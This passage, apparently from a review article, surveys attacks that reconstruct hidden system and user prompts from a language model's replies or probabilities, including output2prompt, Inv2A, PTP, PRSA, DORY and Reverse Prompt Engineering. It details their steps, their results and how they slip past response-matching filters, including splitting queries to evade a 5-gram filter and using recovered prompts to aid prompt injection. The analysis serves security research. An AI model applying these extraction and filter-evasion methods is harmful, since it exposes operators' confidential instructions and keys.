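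SODA can also check its own answer. With access to all the logits, it never accepted a wrong prompt in these tests, because no other prompt it tried produced the same probabilities. An attacker with a copy of the target model could check an inverter's guess the same way, by running the model on the guess and comparing the probabilities with the observed ones.

Some newer methods don't use probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an inverter that works from text outputs, but it assumes the attacker has the target model's parameters. *PTP* (2026) requires neither parameters nor logits and trains an inverter from scratch on text generated by the target model.

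## Reconstructing the prompt from ordinary replies

Most users of a hosted product see only the text of its replies. Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered no prompts exactly from this text. Later inverters do much better, in some cases because they combine many replies to the same hidden prompt. Other methods have a general-purpose language model guess the prompt and revise its guess.

### Four requests and 64 short texts

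In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published output2prompt, an inverter that works from text alone. It recovers a system prompt in four steps:

1. The attacker sends the assistant four harmless requests. They ask it to describe itself, suggest questions for users to ask, name situations in which it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT.
2. Each request asks for 16 short items, so the attacker gets 64 short texts. The model writes each set of 16 in one conversation, where it can see the earlier items and avoid repeating them.
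3. T5's encoder turns each text into a series of vectors, without using the other 63 texts.
4. The software joins the 64 series end to end, and T5's decoder draws on all of them to write a guess at the prompt.

The bike shop's chatbot, for example, might describe itself as an assistant for cyclists and suggest a question about returning a helmet. The attacker would learn from these items that the prompt gives the chatbot a role and probably a returns policy. They would learn the discount limit only if one of the 64 items mentioned it.

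An operator would find it hard to tell these four queries from a curious customer's questions. Zhang and colleagues also want their method to work on products that accept only questions from a fixed list. But the four queries might not be on such a list, and the researchers did not test other questions.

If the hidden text is another user's entire prompt, the attacker can't add any questions. In their tests of this case, Zhang and colleagues used 64 replies to each prompt, cut off after 32 tokens for the base version of Llama 2 and 64 for the chat version. A real attacker would rarely find 64 published replies to the same prompt.

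### Why encoding the texts separately saves memory

An ordinary encoder compares every token in its input with every other token. For n texts of l tokens each, that takes (nl)² comparisons. Output2prompt compares tokens only within the same text, which takes nl² comparisons. With 64 texts of 64 tokens, the number falls from about 16.8 million to 262,144. The encoder's memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of texts instead of quadratically.

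In a test with 16 texts per prompt, encoding the texts separately cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 16 but memory use only by a factor of four, from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes, presumably because the rest of the model also takes up memory. With 128 texts, the ordinary encoder would have needed more than the 48 gigabytes on the researchers' graphics card.

Encoding the texts separately reduces accuracy only slightly, because the texts are largely independent of each other and the decoder can still combine information from all of them. On Llama 2 Chat, an inverter with the ordinary encoder recovered 25.0% of user prompts exactly, compared with 21.1% for output2prompt.

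Training output2prompt took about four hours on one graphics card. It used 30,000 user prompts, compared with more than two million for logit2text, but it needed 64 replies to each prompt, or 1.92 million in total. The two methods therefore needed a similar number of outputs from the target model. The version for system prompts needs only four requests for each of its 25,000 training prompts. An attacker could realistically send those 100,000 requests to a commercial model.

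### Results on user prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt on 1,000 user prompts from the same sources as its training data. They also tested logit2text, as well as a simple method in which a general language model sees two examples of outputs with their prompts and then guesses a third prompt:

| | Llama 2 Chat: exact match | Llama 2 Chat: BLEU | Llama 2, base: exact match | Llama 2, base: BLEU |
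|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2text | 26.6% | 53.4 | 28.5% | 55.6 |
| Output2prompt | 21.1% | 56.8 | 41.0% | 67.7 |
| General model with two examples | 4.0% | 25.9 | 2.0% | 23.5 |

Output2prompt got higher BLEU scores than logit2text on both models, even though it had no access to probabilities. But it used 64 replies, while logit2text used the probabilities for a single token, so the result doesn't mean that text reveals more than probabilities do. On the chat model, PILS, which uses probabilities from many steps of a reply, recovered more prompts exactly than either of them.

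More replies helped output2prompt up to a point. With two replies per prompt, it already had a higher cosine similarity than logit2text, and with 32 it also had a higher BLEU score. Going from 64 to 256 replies raised BLEU by less than one point. Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 1 made the replies less varied and reduced BLEU from 56.9 to 45.0.

The inverter also worked on models it had not been trained on. Without further training, the version for Llama 2 Chat recovered 9.0% of prompts exactly from GPT-3.5, 7.0% from Mistral 7B and 6.1% from Gemma 2B.

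### Results on system prompts

Researchers have few real system prompts to train on, so Zhang and colleagues made synthetic ones. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. GPT-3.5 was also the target model. They then tested the inverter on new synthetic prompts and on the real GPT Store prompts and role prompts that Nazir and colleagues later used, before and after adapting it to each of these two collections:

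| Test prompts | Number tested | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 | Similar outputs likely, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | 1,000 | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Real store prompts | 29 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5% |
| Real store prompts, after adaptation | 29 | 88.8 | 5.6 | 36.3 | 62.1% |
| Role prompts | 103 | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2% |
| Role prompts, after adaptation | 103 | 92.0 | 14.7 | 47.9 | 54.5% |

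The synthetic prompts were an easy test. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them to the same instructions, most of the published examples open in the same way, and the inverter had been trained on 25,000 others like them. They also contained no real secrets. GPT-3.5 had based them on public names and descriptions in the store, so an attacker could probably have produced something similar without querying the application.

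The results for real store prompts are more relevant to operators, but they are much weaker. The guesses shared little of the original wording, with a BLEU score of 6.4. The sample is also very small, at 29 prompts. GPT-4o judged 19 of them (65.5%) likely to produce similar outputs, and the apparent drop after adaptation is a difference of one prompt.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method succeeds on new collections more than 75% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Their results reach that level for role prompts before adaptation and for one set of user prompts after adaptation, but the other figures range from about 40% to 66%. GPT-4o's judgments are also hard to interpret, because adaptation improved the guesses at role prompts on every other measure but lowered the share that GPT-4o approved from 77% to 55%. The researchers think GPT-4o often rejects guesses that are very close to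 the original prompt.

### A recovered prompt

One of the real store prompts was for an assistant that had to give its name as GitHub Copilot. The prompt limited it to software development and listed tasks such as explaining code and writing tests. The assistant also had to follow Microsoft's content policies, avoid infringing copyright, write out a detailed plan before any code, and keep its answers "short and impersonal".

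Before adaptation, the inverter's guess included the assistant's correct name and described it as "an AI programming assistant designed to assist with software development tasks". It mentioned explaining code and generating tests but left out the rules about content, copyright, planning and tone. It also added a claim that the assistant had been trained on a vast number of code repositories. This was not in the prompt and may have come from what GPT-3.5 had already learned about the real Copilot.

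A competitor could use this guess to build a similar programming assistant, but would have to work out its detailed behaviour separately. The guess probably lacks this detail partly because the four requests ask what the assistant is for and not how it handles particular cases.

### Longer prompts and other models

The inverter's guesses were around 200 tokens long, like its training prompts, whatever the length of the original. For synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens, the guesses averaged 204, so they must have left out or compressed about half of the text. Their cosine similarity was still 97.4, almost the same as for prompts of normal length, but BLEU fell from 36.7 to 14.0. Cosine similarity can therefore show that a guess is about the right subject, but it is a poor measure of how many instructions are missing.

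Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used the system-prompt inverter on other models without retraining it:

| Target model | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 37.2 | 74.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 98.4 | 36.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.9 | 30.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 97.2 | 20.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 97.3 | 12.6 | 52.6 |

A closed model therefore protects an operator's prompt less against a text-based inverter than against one that needs probabilities, because the text-based inverter can read ordinary text whatever the target model's vocabulary. These tests again used synthetic prompts, so they show that the method transfers between models, but not that it recovers real prompts well.

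### Reusing the target model

Output2prompt has to learn from examples how prompts relate to replies, although the target model already contains much of this information. In 2025, *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* introduced Inv2A, which uses the target model itself to guess the prompt. Inv2A needs the model's parameters, so it is realistic only against operators that use an open model.

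The simplest version of the idea is to give a reply to the model and let it produce the prompt. This worked badly in a test on GPT-2, with a BLEU score of only 4.75. Inv2A therefore puts a trained encoder in front of the model:

1. T5's encoder converts each reply into a series of vectors, separately from any other replies.
2. A small extra layer converts these vectors into the format of the target model's own input vectors.
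3. The target model reads the converted vectors as if they were text and writes a guess at the prompt.

Training changes the encoder and the extra layer but not the target model. In the first phase, the encoder learns to produce similar vectors for replies to the same prompt and dissimilar vectors for replies to different prompts. This makes the vectors depend less on the random wording of a particular reply. In the second phase, the encoder and the extra layer learn to make the target model reproduce the correct prompt.

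The researchers used 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each of eight collections of user prompts, and the same numbers from Zhang and colleagues' synthetic system prompts. The target was Llama 2 Chat. Inv2A had one reply for each user prompt, and eight replies to different questions for each system prompt. The researchers also trained output2prompt and logit2text themselves, and had GPT-4o guess prompts after seeing four examples:

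| | User prompts: BLEU | User prompts: exact match | System prompts: BLEU | System prompts: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2text | 21.5 | 0.05% | 9.6 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with four examples | 26.8 | 4.3% | 11.0 | 0% |
| Output2prompt | 35.3 | 4.0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| Inv2A | 41.8 | 10.4% | 24.3 | 0.4% |

Inv2A recovered more than twice as many user prompts exactly as output2prompt did. It recovered two of 500 system prompts exactly (0.4%). It matched output2prompt's results with 20% to 30% of the training data.

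Output2prompt did much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where it had a BLEU score of 36.8 on synthetic system prompts. The two studies differed in several ways, including the target model, the amount of training data and probably the number of replies. Their cosine similarities are not comparable either, because they used different embedding models.

Reusing the target model may matter less than the method's design suggests. In a separate comparison, Inv2A's BLEU score fell only from 35.2 to 33.4 when the researchers used Qwen2, an unrelated model, instead of the target model to write the guess. Most of the advantage over output2prompt may therefore come from using a large modern language model instead of T5's much smaller decoder. If so, an attacker could get most of the benefit without the target model's parameters, though the researchers did not test such a version against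 a closed model.

The encoder trained for Llama 2 Chat was also tested on other open models. Its BLEU score was 40.4 on the 13B version of Llama 2, 29.4 on Llama 3 8B and 27.0 on Qwen2 7B, higher than output2prompt's score in each case.

### Generating text backwards

Inv2A and output2prompt both train a pretrained model on real prompts. In July 2026, *PTP* described an inverter that starts with random parameters and learns mainly from text generated by the target model. PTP stands for previous-token prediction, meaning that the inverter predicts each token from the ones that come after it.

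Suppose a customer writes "Suggest a bike lock" and the chatbot replies "Try a steel U-lock". If each word is one token, the exchange in reverse order is "U-lock steel a Try lock bike a Suggest". An inverter that has learned to continue reversed text can start from "U-lock steel a Try" and produce "lock bike a Suggest". Reversing this output gives the prompt.

Training has two stages:

1. The researchers give the target model a single token and let it continue for 256 tokens. They do this for every token in the vocabulary, reverse the results and train the inverter on them. Each pass through the data uses fresh text.
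2. They then have the target model answer a small number of real prompts, reverse each prompt together with its reply, and train the inverter on these examples.

The main target was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. One pass takes about 38 million tokens of generated text, which one graphics card can produce in roughly an hour. The second stage used 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT. The inverter was tested on another 100.

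The method needs only one reply per prompt. Exact recovery also requires the target model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The first stage requires an interface that simply continues the text it is given. Chat products usually don't offer this, since they add a system prompt and treat the user's text as a message.

| | BLEU | Longest common subsequence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
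| PTP | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| Output2prompt, trained on 30,000 prompts and adapted to ShareGPT | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 |

The inverter clearly beat output2prompt on BLEU but was slightly behind on the other two measures. The distribution of scores helps explain this, since many of the inverter's guesses were nearly perfect while a smaller group scored low. Output2prompt's guesses were apparently perfect less often but closer to the original on average.

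*PTP* also reports an "exact match" of 64.8%, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word. Every such prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would be at least 64.8, and it is only 63.6. Both scores may count only tokens that match at the same position, in which case one extra word near the start would make the tokens after it count as mismatches. The 64.8% is therefore not comparable with output2prompt's 21.1% or Inv2A's 10.4%.

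The researchers argue that the inverter acquires its ability in the first stage and that real prompts mostly improve its formatting. But when they used 30,000 prompts from a different collection in the second stage, BLEU on the same ShareGPT test fell to 25.8. The high score seems to depend on real examples from the same source as the test prompts.

The researchers tested the method only on short user prompts, not on system prompts. Its BLEU score fell to 17 when the target was Llama 2 7B Chat and the inverter still used Qwen's design and vocabulary.

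The inverter can also produce several guesses from one reply. In a published example, the researchers sampled seven guesses at a question about finding out competitors' prices, and one was exactly right. An attacker would not know which guess was right, but could run each one on the target model and compare the new replies with the original.

### Asking a general model to guess

Like trained inverters, general-purpose chatbots can guess prompts from replies. Zhao and colleagues credit Sha and Zhang with the first systematic work on this, published in 2024 as *Prompt Stealing Attacks against Large Language Models*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method uses a classifier to determine what type of prompt produced a reply, then has ChatGPT write a prompt of that type.

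The general model with two examples in the earlier table is Zhang and colleagues' simplified version of this approach. It has no classifier, so its 4.0% exact-match rate on Llama 2 Chat doesn't show how well the full method works.

Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on a commercial chatbot, whose provider can change it or make it refuse. An inverter running on the attacker's own computer avoids this problem, but so does an open general model run locally.

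General models have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. The Inv2A paper applied output2prompt to four new target models and tested it on a set of messages unlike its training data. GPT-4o, given only a few examples, had a higher BLEU score than output2prompt on all four. On Llama 2 13B, for instance, GPT-4o scored 29.6 and output2prompt 12.4. Newer general models would presumably do better than GPT-4o, while output2prompt's T5 decoder would stay the same unless someone replaced it.

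### PRSA: a prompt that does the same job

In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to find a substitute prompt that produces similar outputs. They considered a marketplace where people sell prompts for up to $20 and show a sample input and output to attract buyers, and an application in the GPT Store that an attacker can question only a few times for free.

A single example makes it hard to tell which features of an output come from the prompt. PRSA's first phase, called mutation, addresses this by practising on known prompts. For a category such as advertising copy, it works like this:

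1. The researchers collect public prompts of the same category.
2. A language model sees an input and output from one of these prompts and guesses the prompt.
3. They run the guess and compare its output with the original output, looking at features such as style, logic and sentence structure.
4. They add the differences to a list of things that the model should pay attention to, and repeat the process.

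The model then uses the finished list when it guesses the hidden prompt. For instance, the list might include a check for whether an advertisement follows a fixed structure.

The second phase, pruning, removes details specific to the sample input. Suppose the bike shop buys a prompt that writes product descriptions, and the sample shows one for a helmet. A guess at the prompt might be "Write a cheerful two-sentence description of a cycling helmet". PRSA masks the words in the guess that are close in meaning to the input, which leaves a template that also works for locks and lights.

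The researchers report a success rate of up to 48% with a single query on GPT Store applications that had instructions against disclosing their prompts. Attempts to make the applications state their prompts succeeded in only 8% of cases. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, gives PRSA's success rate as about 30% on 50 popular applications. The survey may be giving an average or using results from another version of the work. Success here does not require an exact match, because a substitute prompt can do the same job in different words.

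Yang and colleagues regard the response-matching filter as an easy defence against prompt leaking that needs few resources. The studies of altered text described earlier suggest that this is too optimistic, but the paper's main point doesn't depend on that view. On a marketplace, the seller publishes the sample output voluntarily, so a filter has no conversation to check.

### DORY: using the model's confidence

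In *DORY*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined a guess from a general model with information about token probabilities. Their method needs the reply and the probability of each token in it, but not the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. An interface that returns only the top logprob is therefore enough with greedy decoding.

The method relies on a pattern that the researchers found in three models. They measured a model's uncertainty about a token as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Uncertainty was 40% to 61% lower for tokens that also occurred in the prompt than for other tokens. This makes sense, because a model that is repeating something from its prompt gives the next word a high probability.

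Suppose the bike shop's chatbot replies "The limit is ten percent", and the five words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. Their uncertainties are 0.69, 1.20, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02, with an average of 0.41. DORY then works as follows:

1. A general model sees a few examples and drafts a prompt from the reply.
2. The software finds the reply's key sentence and keeps the words with below-average uncertainty as a hint. Here these are "is", "ten" and "percent".
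3. It runs the draft and extracts a hint from the new reply in the same way. If the draft assumed a limit of five percent, this hint might include "five".
4. It marks words that appear only in the second hint as noise, because they suggest a mistake in the draft.
5. The general model writes a final guess using the reply, the draft, the hint and the noise.

Gao and colleagues tested DORY on three collections of user prompts, with 10,000 from each. On GPT-3.5, its BLEU scores were 24.4, 17.7 and 27.6, compared with 15.0, 12.9 and 11.7 for a general model given five examples and no probabilities. The improvement was less clear on other measures. On the first collection, DORY was very slightly worse in both longest common subsequence and similarity of meaning.

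### Reverse Prompt Engineering: comparing replies

A general model can also improve a guess without probabilities, by checking what the guess produces. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, did this with five replies and no training. In their tests, GPT-3.5 tended to include details of the reply in its guess at the prompt when given only one reply. In one example about ideas for start-up companies, its guess included cybersecurity and customer service, which came from the reply. With five replies, the model could compare which features stayed the same and which varied.

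The full method resembles a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly changes a set of candidates and keeps the best:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the five replies and writes five candidate prompts.
2. It runs each candidate once and compares the new reply with the five originals, counting the single words they share.
3. Each candidate's score is the average of its mean similarity and its highest similarity to the originals. Similarities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, have a mean of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.6, so the score is 0.5.
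4. For each candidate, GPT-3.5 describes how the new reply differs from the originals and revises the prompt accordingly.
5. Revised prompts with high scores replace old ones with low scores. After five rounds, the best candidate becomes the final guess.

The search takes 230 queries per prompt, but the attacker can send them directly to GPT-3.5. Only the five original replies have to come from the product, so its operator would not see the search queries.

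Li and Klabjan measured accuracy only by cosine similarity. On their main set of 100 prompts, the same guesses scored 90.1 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71.2 with another. On 100 role prompts, for which output2prompt had all 64 of the texts it normally uses, their method's similarity was higher than output2prompt's by 2.3% with the first embedding model and 8.1% with the second.

*PTP* reports much worse results with the same method. On 100 ShareGPT prompts, it scored 2.4 on BLEU and 65.3 on cosine similarity, far below both PTP and output2prompt. But its recovered prompts produced replies about as close in meaning to the original replies as those from PTP's prompts, at 88.8 and 88.1. The method chooses candidates by their replies, so it can find a prompt that works similarly without finding the original words.

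Li and Klabjan also tested whether recovered prompts were useful. They took marketing plans, video game designs and song lyrics, inferred a prompt from each, and changed the prompt's subject to produce new texts. Seven readers compared these with texts from standard templates and preferred the ones from recovered prompts in 66 of 84 judgments. Because the test did not include the original prompts, it shows that the recovered prompts had some value but not how much of the originals' quality they preserved.

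### How the methods compare

| Method and test | What the attacker needs | Replies per prompt | Training | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output2prompt, user prompts | Text | 64 | 30,000 prompts | BLEU 56.8, exact match 21.1% |
| Output2prompt, synthetic system prompts | Text | 64 short texts from 4 requests | 25,000 prompts | BLEU 36.8, cosine 98.1 |
| Output2prompt, real store prompts | Text | 64 short texts from 4 requests | The same 25,000 prompts | BLEU 6.4, cosine 89.9 |
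| Inv2A, user prompts | Text and model parameters | 1 | 15,000 prompts per collection | BLEU 41.8, exact match 10.4% |
| Inv2A, synthetic system prompts | Text and model parameters | 8 | 15,000 prompts | BLEU 24.3, exact match 0.4% |
| PTP, short user prompts | Text and tokeniser | 1 | Generated text and 400 prompts | BLEU 63.1, cosine 86.1 |
| PRSA, GPT Store applications | Text | As few as 1 | Public prompts of the same category | Up to 48% success |
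| DORY, user prompts on GPT-3.5 | Text and probabilities of its tokens | 1 | None, only a few examples | BLEU 17.7 to 27.6 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering, mixed prompts | Text | 5 | None | Cosine 90.1 or 71.2 |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different target models and prompts. Output2prompt's BLEU scores in the table range from 6.4 to 56.8, a wider gap than between most of the methods. Cosine similarities are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model, and PRSA's success rate has no equivalent in the other rows.

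Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Inv2A and PTP each beat output2prompt on BLEU when tested on the same prompts, although the newer method's developers ran the test in each case. Of the system prompts in the table, only the 29 real store prompts and the GPT Store applications in PRSA's test came from products that people use.

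## How accurate the reconstructions are, and whether a filter would have caught them

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that detection and filtering are ineffective against output2prompt because it sends only normal queries. This is a good argument about filters that examine the user's requests, since any customer might ask a chatbot what it can do. It is weaker for response-matching filters, which examine the reply, because the answer to an innocent question can still repeat five words of the prompt.

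### No direct test

Zhang and colleagues did not test their attack against a filter. The only defence they tried was an instruction not to repeat the prompt, which they added to one system prompt. Llama 2 Chat had recited this prompt on request, but refused once it contained the instruction. This result has no bearing on inversion because it concerns direct requests. Nazir and colleagues also gave their inverter unfiltered outputs.

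Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tried output2prompt on GPT-4o with and without an instruction against disclosure. They scored each guess out of 100 for similarity of meaning to the real prompt. Output2prompt scored 42.4 without the instruction and 43.2 with it, while the score for a direct request fell from 54.1 to 49.4. The instruction doesn't forbid answering output2prompt's four questions, so unsurprisingly its score barely changed. But the guesses were poor either way, and the experiment tested an instruction to the model rather than a filter.

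*PromptKeeper* (2024) may come closest to the missing test, because it evaluates a defence against both ordinary and adversarial queries. The defence uses a statistical test to judge whether a reply leaks the prompt, and if so, has the model write a new one. It does not look for matching runs of words, so its results can't show how well a 5-gram filter would do. The case against response-matching filters therefore rests mostly on reasoning about which replies they would block.

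### How much the replies repeat

Nazir and colleagues examined whether repetition explained why longer replies helped their inverter, PILS. They added the target model's output one step at a time and marked the points where PILS first became able to recover a word of the prompt just after the target model had written that word. They concluded that models tend to echo their prompts. Base models do so verbatim, while chat models, whose training discourages word-for-word repetition, paraphrase.

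This analysis consists of a few charts. The researchers did not count how often replies repeated the prompt or compare accuracy between replies that repeated it and those that didn't. Their paper therefore doesn't show what share of PILS's successes a filter would have prevented.

Another of their results supports the distinction between base and chat models. They tried a set of queries that directly ask the model for its prompt. On the base version of Llama 2, the best query recovered 61.5% of programming tasks and 64.5% of helpful/harmless messages exactly, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for PILS. On Llama 2 Chat, none of these queries recovered any prompt exactly.

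The researchers also published examples of prompts, replies and guesses for Llama 2 Chat. Comparing the wording of five of them gives an idea of what a filter would do:

| Hidden prompt | Longest run repeated in the reply | PILS's guess |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a Python script that averages an array | 8 words | Exact |
| A question about streaming and the music industry | 5 words | Exact |
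| A question about women as US presidents | 5 words | Exact |
| A request to correct and tidy some Python code | 3 words | Leaves out Python and the errors |
| A request for an email to a friend about a holiday | 3 words | Right idea, different wording |

A 5-gram filter that ignores capitalization would have blocked the replies behind all three exact recoveries, but not those behind the other two reconstructions. A case-sensitive filter would also have missed the reply about streaming. Five hand-picked examples can't establish a rate, but they suggest that PILS is most accurate when the reply restates the prompt, which is also when a filter has matching text to detect.

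Replies to the same prompt can also differ in how much of it they repeat. Zhang and colleagues print three replies to a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. One repeats seven consecutive words of the question, and the other two repeat no more than three, so a 5-gram filter would block only the first. Output2prompt can work with fewer than its usual 64 replies, so losing a third of them would not stop it. But this might hurt the reconstruction more than losing a random third would, because the filter removes the replies closest to the prompt.

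All of these were user prompts, and an operator has no reason to block a reply that repeats the user's own question. The system prompt is the more important case.

### Ordinary replies to a system prompt

A single word may decide whether a filter blocks a general description of an assistant. The real GitHub Copilot prompt that Zhang and colleagues tried to recover begins by describing the model as "an AI programming assistant". If the assistant introduces itself with "I am an AI programming assistant", it repeats those four consecutive words, and a 5-gram filter lets the reply through because it only blocks matches of five or more.

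One of their synthetic prompts is for an assistant named the "SwiftUI Best Practices Advisor" (SwiftUI is Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces). If this assistant says "I am the SwiftUI Best Practices Advisor", the filter blocks the response because the name repeats five words of the prompt, although the operator presumably wants users to know it.

Output2prompt is more exposed to such accidental matches than an ordinary conversation, because each of its four requests asks for 16 items in one reply. Suppose each item has an independent 10% chance of repeating five words of the prompt. A reply with 16 items then has a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing the filter, and the attacker would probably lose most of the evidence. But the attacker could ask for the items one at a time, and about 58 of the 64 would get through. A filter might therefore stop the published attack but give little protection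 against a slightly different version.

The guess may contain long pieces of the prompt even if no reply did. For the SwiftUI assistant, output2prompt reproduced 11 consecutive words, "maximizing the potential of SwiftUI while adhering to industry best practices". A filter would have blocked a reply containing this phrase, but it never checks the guess. The phrase may not have come from the replies, because similar stock phrases are common in the inverter's training prompts.

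### Probabilities that have already left the server

Blocking a reply may not block its logprobs, because some services send each token and its logprobs as soon as the model generates them. On those services, the customer already has the logprobs by the time the filter finds a match.

Other services might wait for the filter but then delete only the text. The customer would still receive the logprobs and might be able to recover the reply from them, because interfaces that return logprobs usually list each value with its token. With greedy decoding, the reply consists of the most probable token at each position, so the list would contain the text that the filter had removed.

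An operator can avoid both problems by holding back the text and the probabilities until the filter has checked the whole reply. This would make PILS less effective whenever a long reply repeats the prompt, but it would not help against an inverter that uses only the first token. On Llama 2 Chat, PILS recovered about 24% of familiar prompts exactly from one step of output and 51% from 64 steps. Even with a perfectly enforced 5-gram filter, an attacker could therefore recover nearly half as many of these prompts as PILS does at its best, as long as the interface returns enough probabilities.

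### Why high similarity scores say little

The accuracy of a guess depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on cosine similarity, which varies much less between methods than the other scores do. These are their results for user prompts on Llama 2 Chat:

| Method | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, average | 85.8 | 11.1 | 0% |
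| Direct requests, best | 92.9 | 31.2 | 0% |
| Logit2text | 93.5 | 53.4 | 26.6% |
| General model with two examples | 94.1 | 25.9 | 4.0% |
| Output2prompt | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% |

The general model scored slightly higher than logit2text on cosine similarity, even though its BLEU score was half as high and it recovered less than a sixth as many prompts exactly. The embedding mainly captures a text's subject and type, and a rough guess usually gets those right. This is what Nazir and colleagues mean when they call the measure saturated.

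The scores are easier to interpret if the scale starts at the level of a poor guess. Morris and colleagues' weakest guesses scored 75 to 79. If 77 counts as zero and 100 stays at 100, output2prompt's 98.1 on synthetic system prompts becomes 92, which is still very good, but its 89.9 on real store prompts becomes 56 and its 83.9 on role prompts becomes 30. The right starting point will vary between sets of prompts, but the rescaled numbers are closer to what BLEU shows.

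Measures based on wording have the opposite weakness, because they can give a high score to a guess with the wrong meaning. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that tells the model to refuse each of these tasks scored 59 on BLEU, while one with the right meaning, set out as labelled fields, scored 2.5. BERTScore, which compares texts using word embeddings, also gave the wrong version a higher score, 97 to 87.

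Li and colleagues had a language model list the important terms in each real prompt, such as the assistant's identity, tools and constraints, and then calculated the share of these terms that appeared in the guess. This measure, keyword recall, better shows whether a guess contains the functional parts of a prompt, but it doesn't penalise additions. One guess at a warehouse assistant's prompt scored 100% even though it added duties that weren't in the prompt, including regulatory compliance and supplier reliability.

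### What "functionally similar" means

A copied prompt is useful if it makes a model behave like the original. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict whether a guess would do this, and they use a prompt for a job interview coach to show how noisy its answers are. GPT-4o accepted their original inverter's guess but rejected the adapted inverter's, although the second had a much higher cosine similarity (94.6 compared with 85.7).

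In this case they also ran the real prompt and both guesses on the same question, and got three similar answers. But the question was a request for a curriculum for a front-end engineer, followed by two questions. That is almost exactly the task in the real prompt, so a model with no system prompt would probably have given a similar answer. A better test would be to type just "front-end engineer", because only the real prompt has instructions for handling a job title.

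Li and colleagues compared behaviour more directly by running real and recovered prompts on new tasks. Some tests involved *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software, for example by clicking through web pages. Agents given prompts recovered by older methods often produced internal text fairly similar to that of agents given the real prompts, but most did not take the same actions. Li and colleagues attribute the similar text to the underlying model's ability to interpret the task whatever its prompt. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence that an attacker has recovered the instructions.

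A rough guess may still be useful for other attacks. Li and colleagues tested whether recovered prompts helped with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The success rate rose from 13% without a recovered prompt to 41% with output2prompt's guess and 77% with their own method's. However, they also changed the wording of the injected instruction when they included a guess. They did not test the new wording with an unrelated prompt, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the recovered information.

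### Details that reconstructions miss

Inverters usually recover the subject of a prompt better than its details. Logit2text replaced John Steinbeck with J.D. Salinger. Output2prompt also sometimes gets names wrong, and it renamed a longer version of the "SwiftUI Best Practices Advisor" prompt the "SwiftUI Code Guide". In another example, a user wrote about recording people while they wear a virtual reality headset, and the guess said "while they are wet" instead. Such a guess fits the surrounding text well enough to look convincing to someone who hasn't seen the original.

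Reconstructions also tend to omit rules for unusual situations. One real store prompt told the assistant to act as a front-end developer, answer in the language of the question, and never admit to not knowing something. Output2prompt recovered the role and all four technologies named in the prompt, but neither rule. Its questions were all in English and about the assistant in general, so the replies were unlikely to reveal either rule.

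Many prompts contain worked examples, which show the model a sample request and a good answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that output2prompt may fail to recover these exactly. Suppose the bike shop's prompt includes a sample complaint about a bent wheel, with a short, apologetic answer. The chatbot's later replies would match the length and tone of the sample answer but would rarely mention a bent wheel, so the attacker could learn the style from them without learning the example.

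A prompt can also contain instructions that apply only after a secret keyword. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as an expert on future technology. They expect output2prompt to find only the historian role. If the model follows the prompt perfectly, its replies to queries without the keyword contain no evidence of the second role.

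Real models process the whole prompt every time, and the stories in Holtzman and West's experiment showed that a secret can influence unrelated text. If a user asks when the assistant would be useful, it might hint at the second role by mentioning technology. An operator therefore can't rely on a keyword to hide that role, though an attacker may still fail to find it.

Access keys are probably the part of a prompt least vulnerable to inversion. In the travel planner that Yang and colleagues examined, any other valid key would have produced the same routes, so the replies contained practically no information about the key. A random key of 32 hexadecimal characters also has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is far too many to guess.

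Direct leaking is a much greater danger to keys, since a single reply can contain the whole string. A 5-gram filter that counts words might miss a reply that gives only the key, because the entire key is one word. A filter that counts tokens would do better, because a random string usually consists of many tokens.

### Extraction from real products

Three studies from 2026 show how well prompts stay hidden outside small laboratory tests. In the broadest, Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six platforms and found leak rates from 81% to 93.5%, depending on the platform. Four of the platforms host agents with tools and configurable workflows, so the problem is not limited to simple chatbots. The vendors Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

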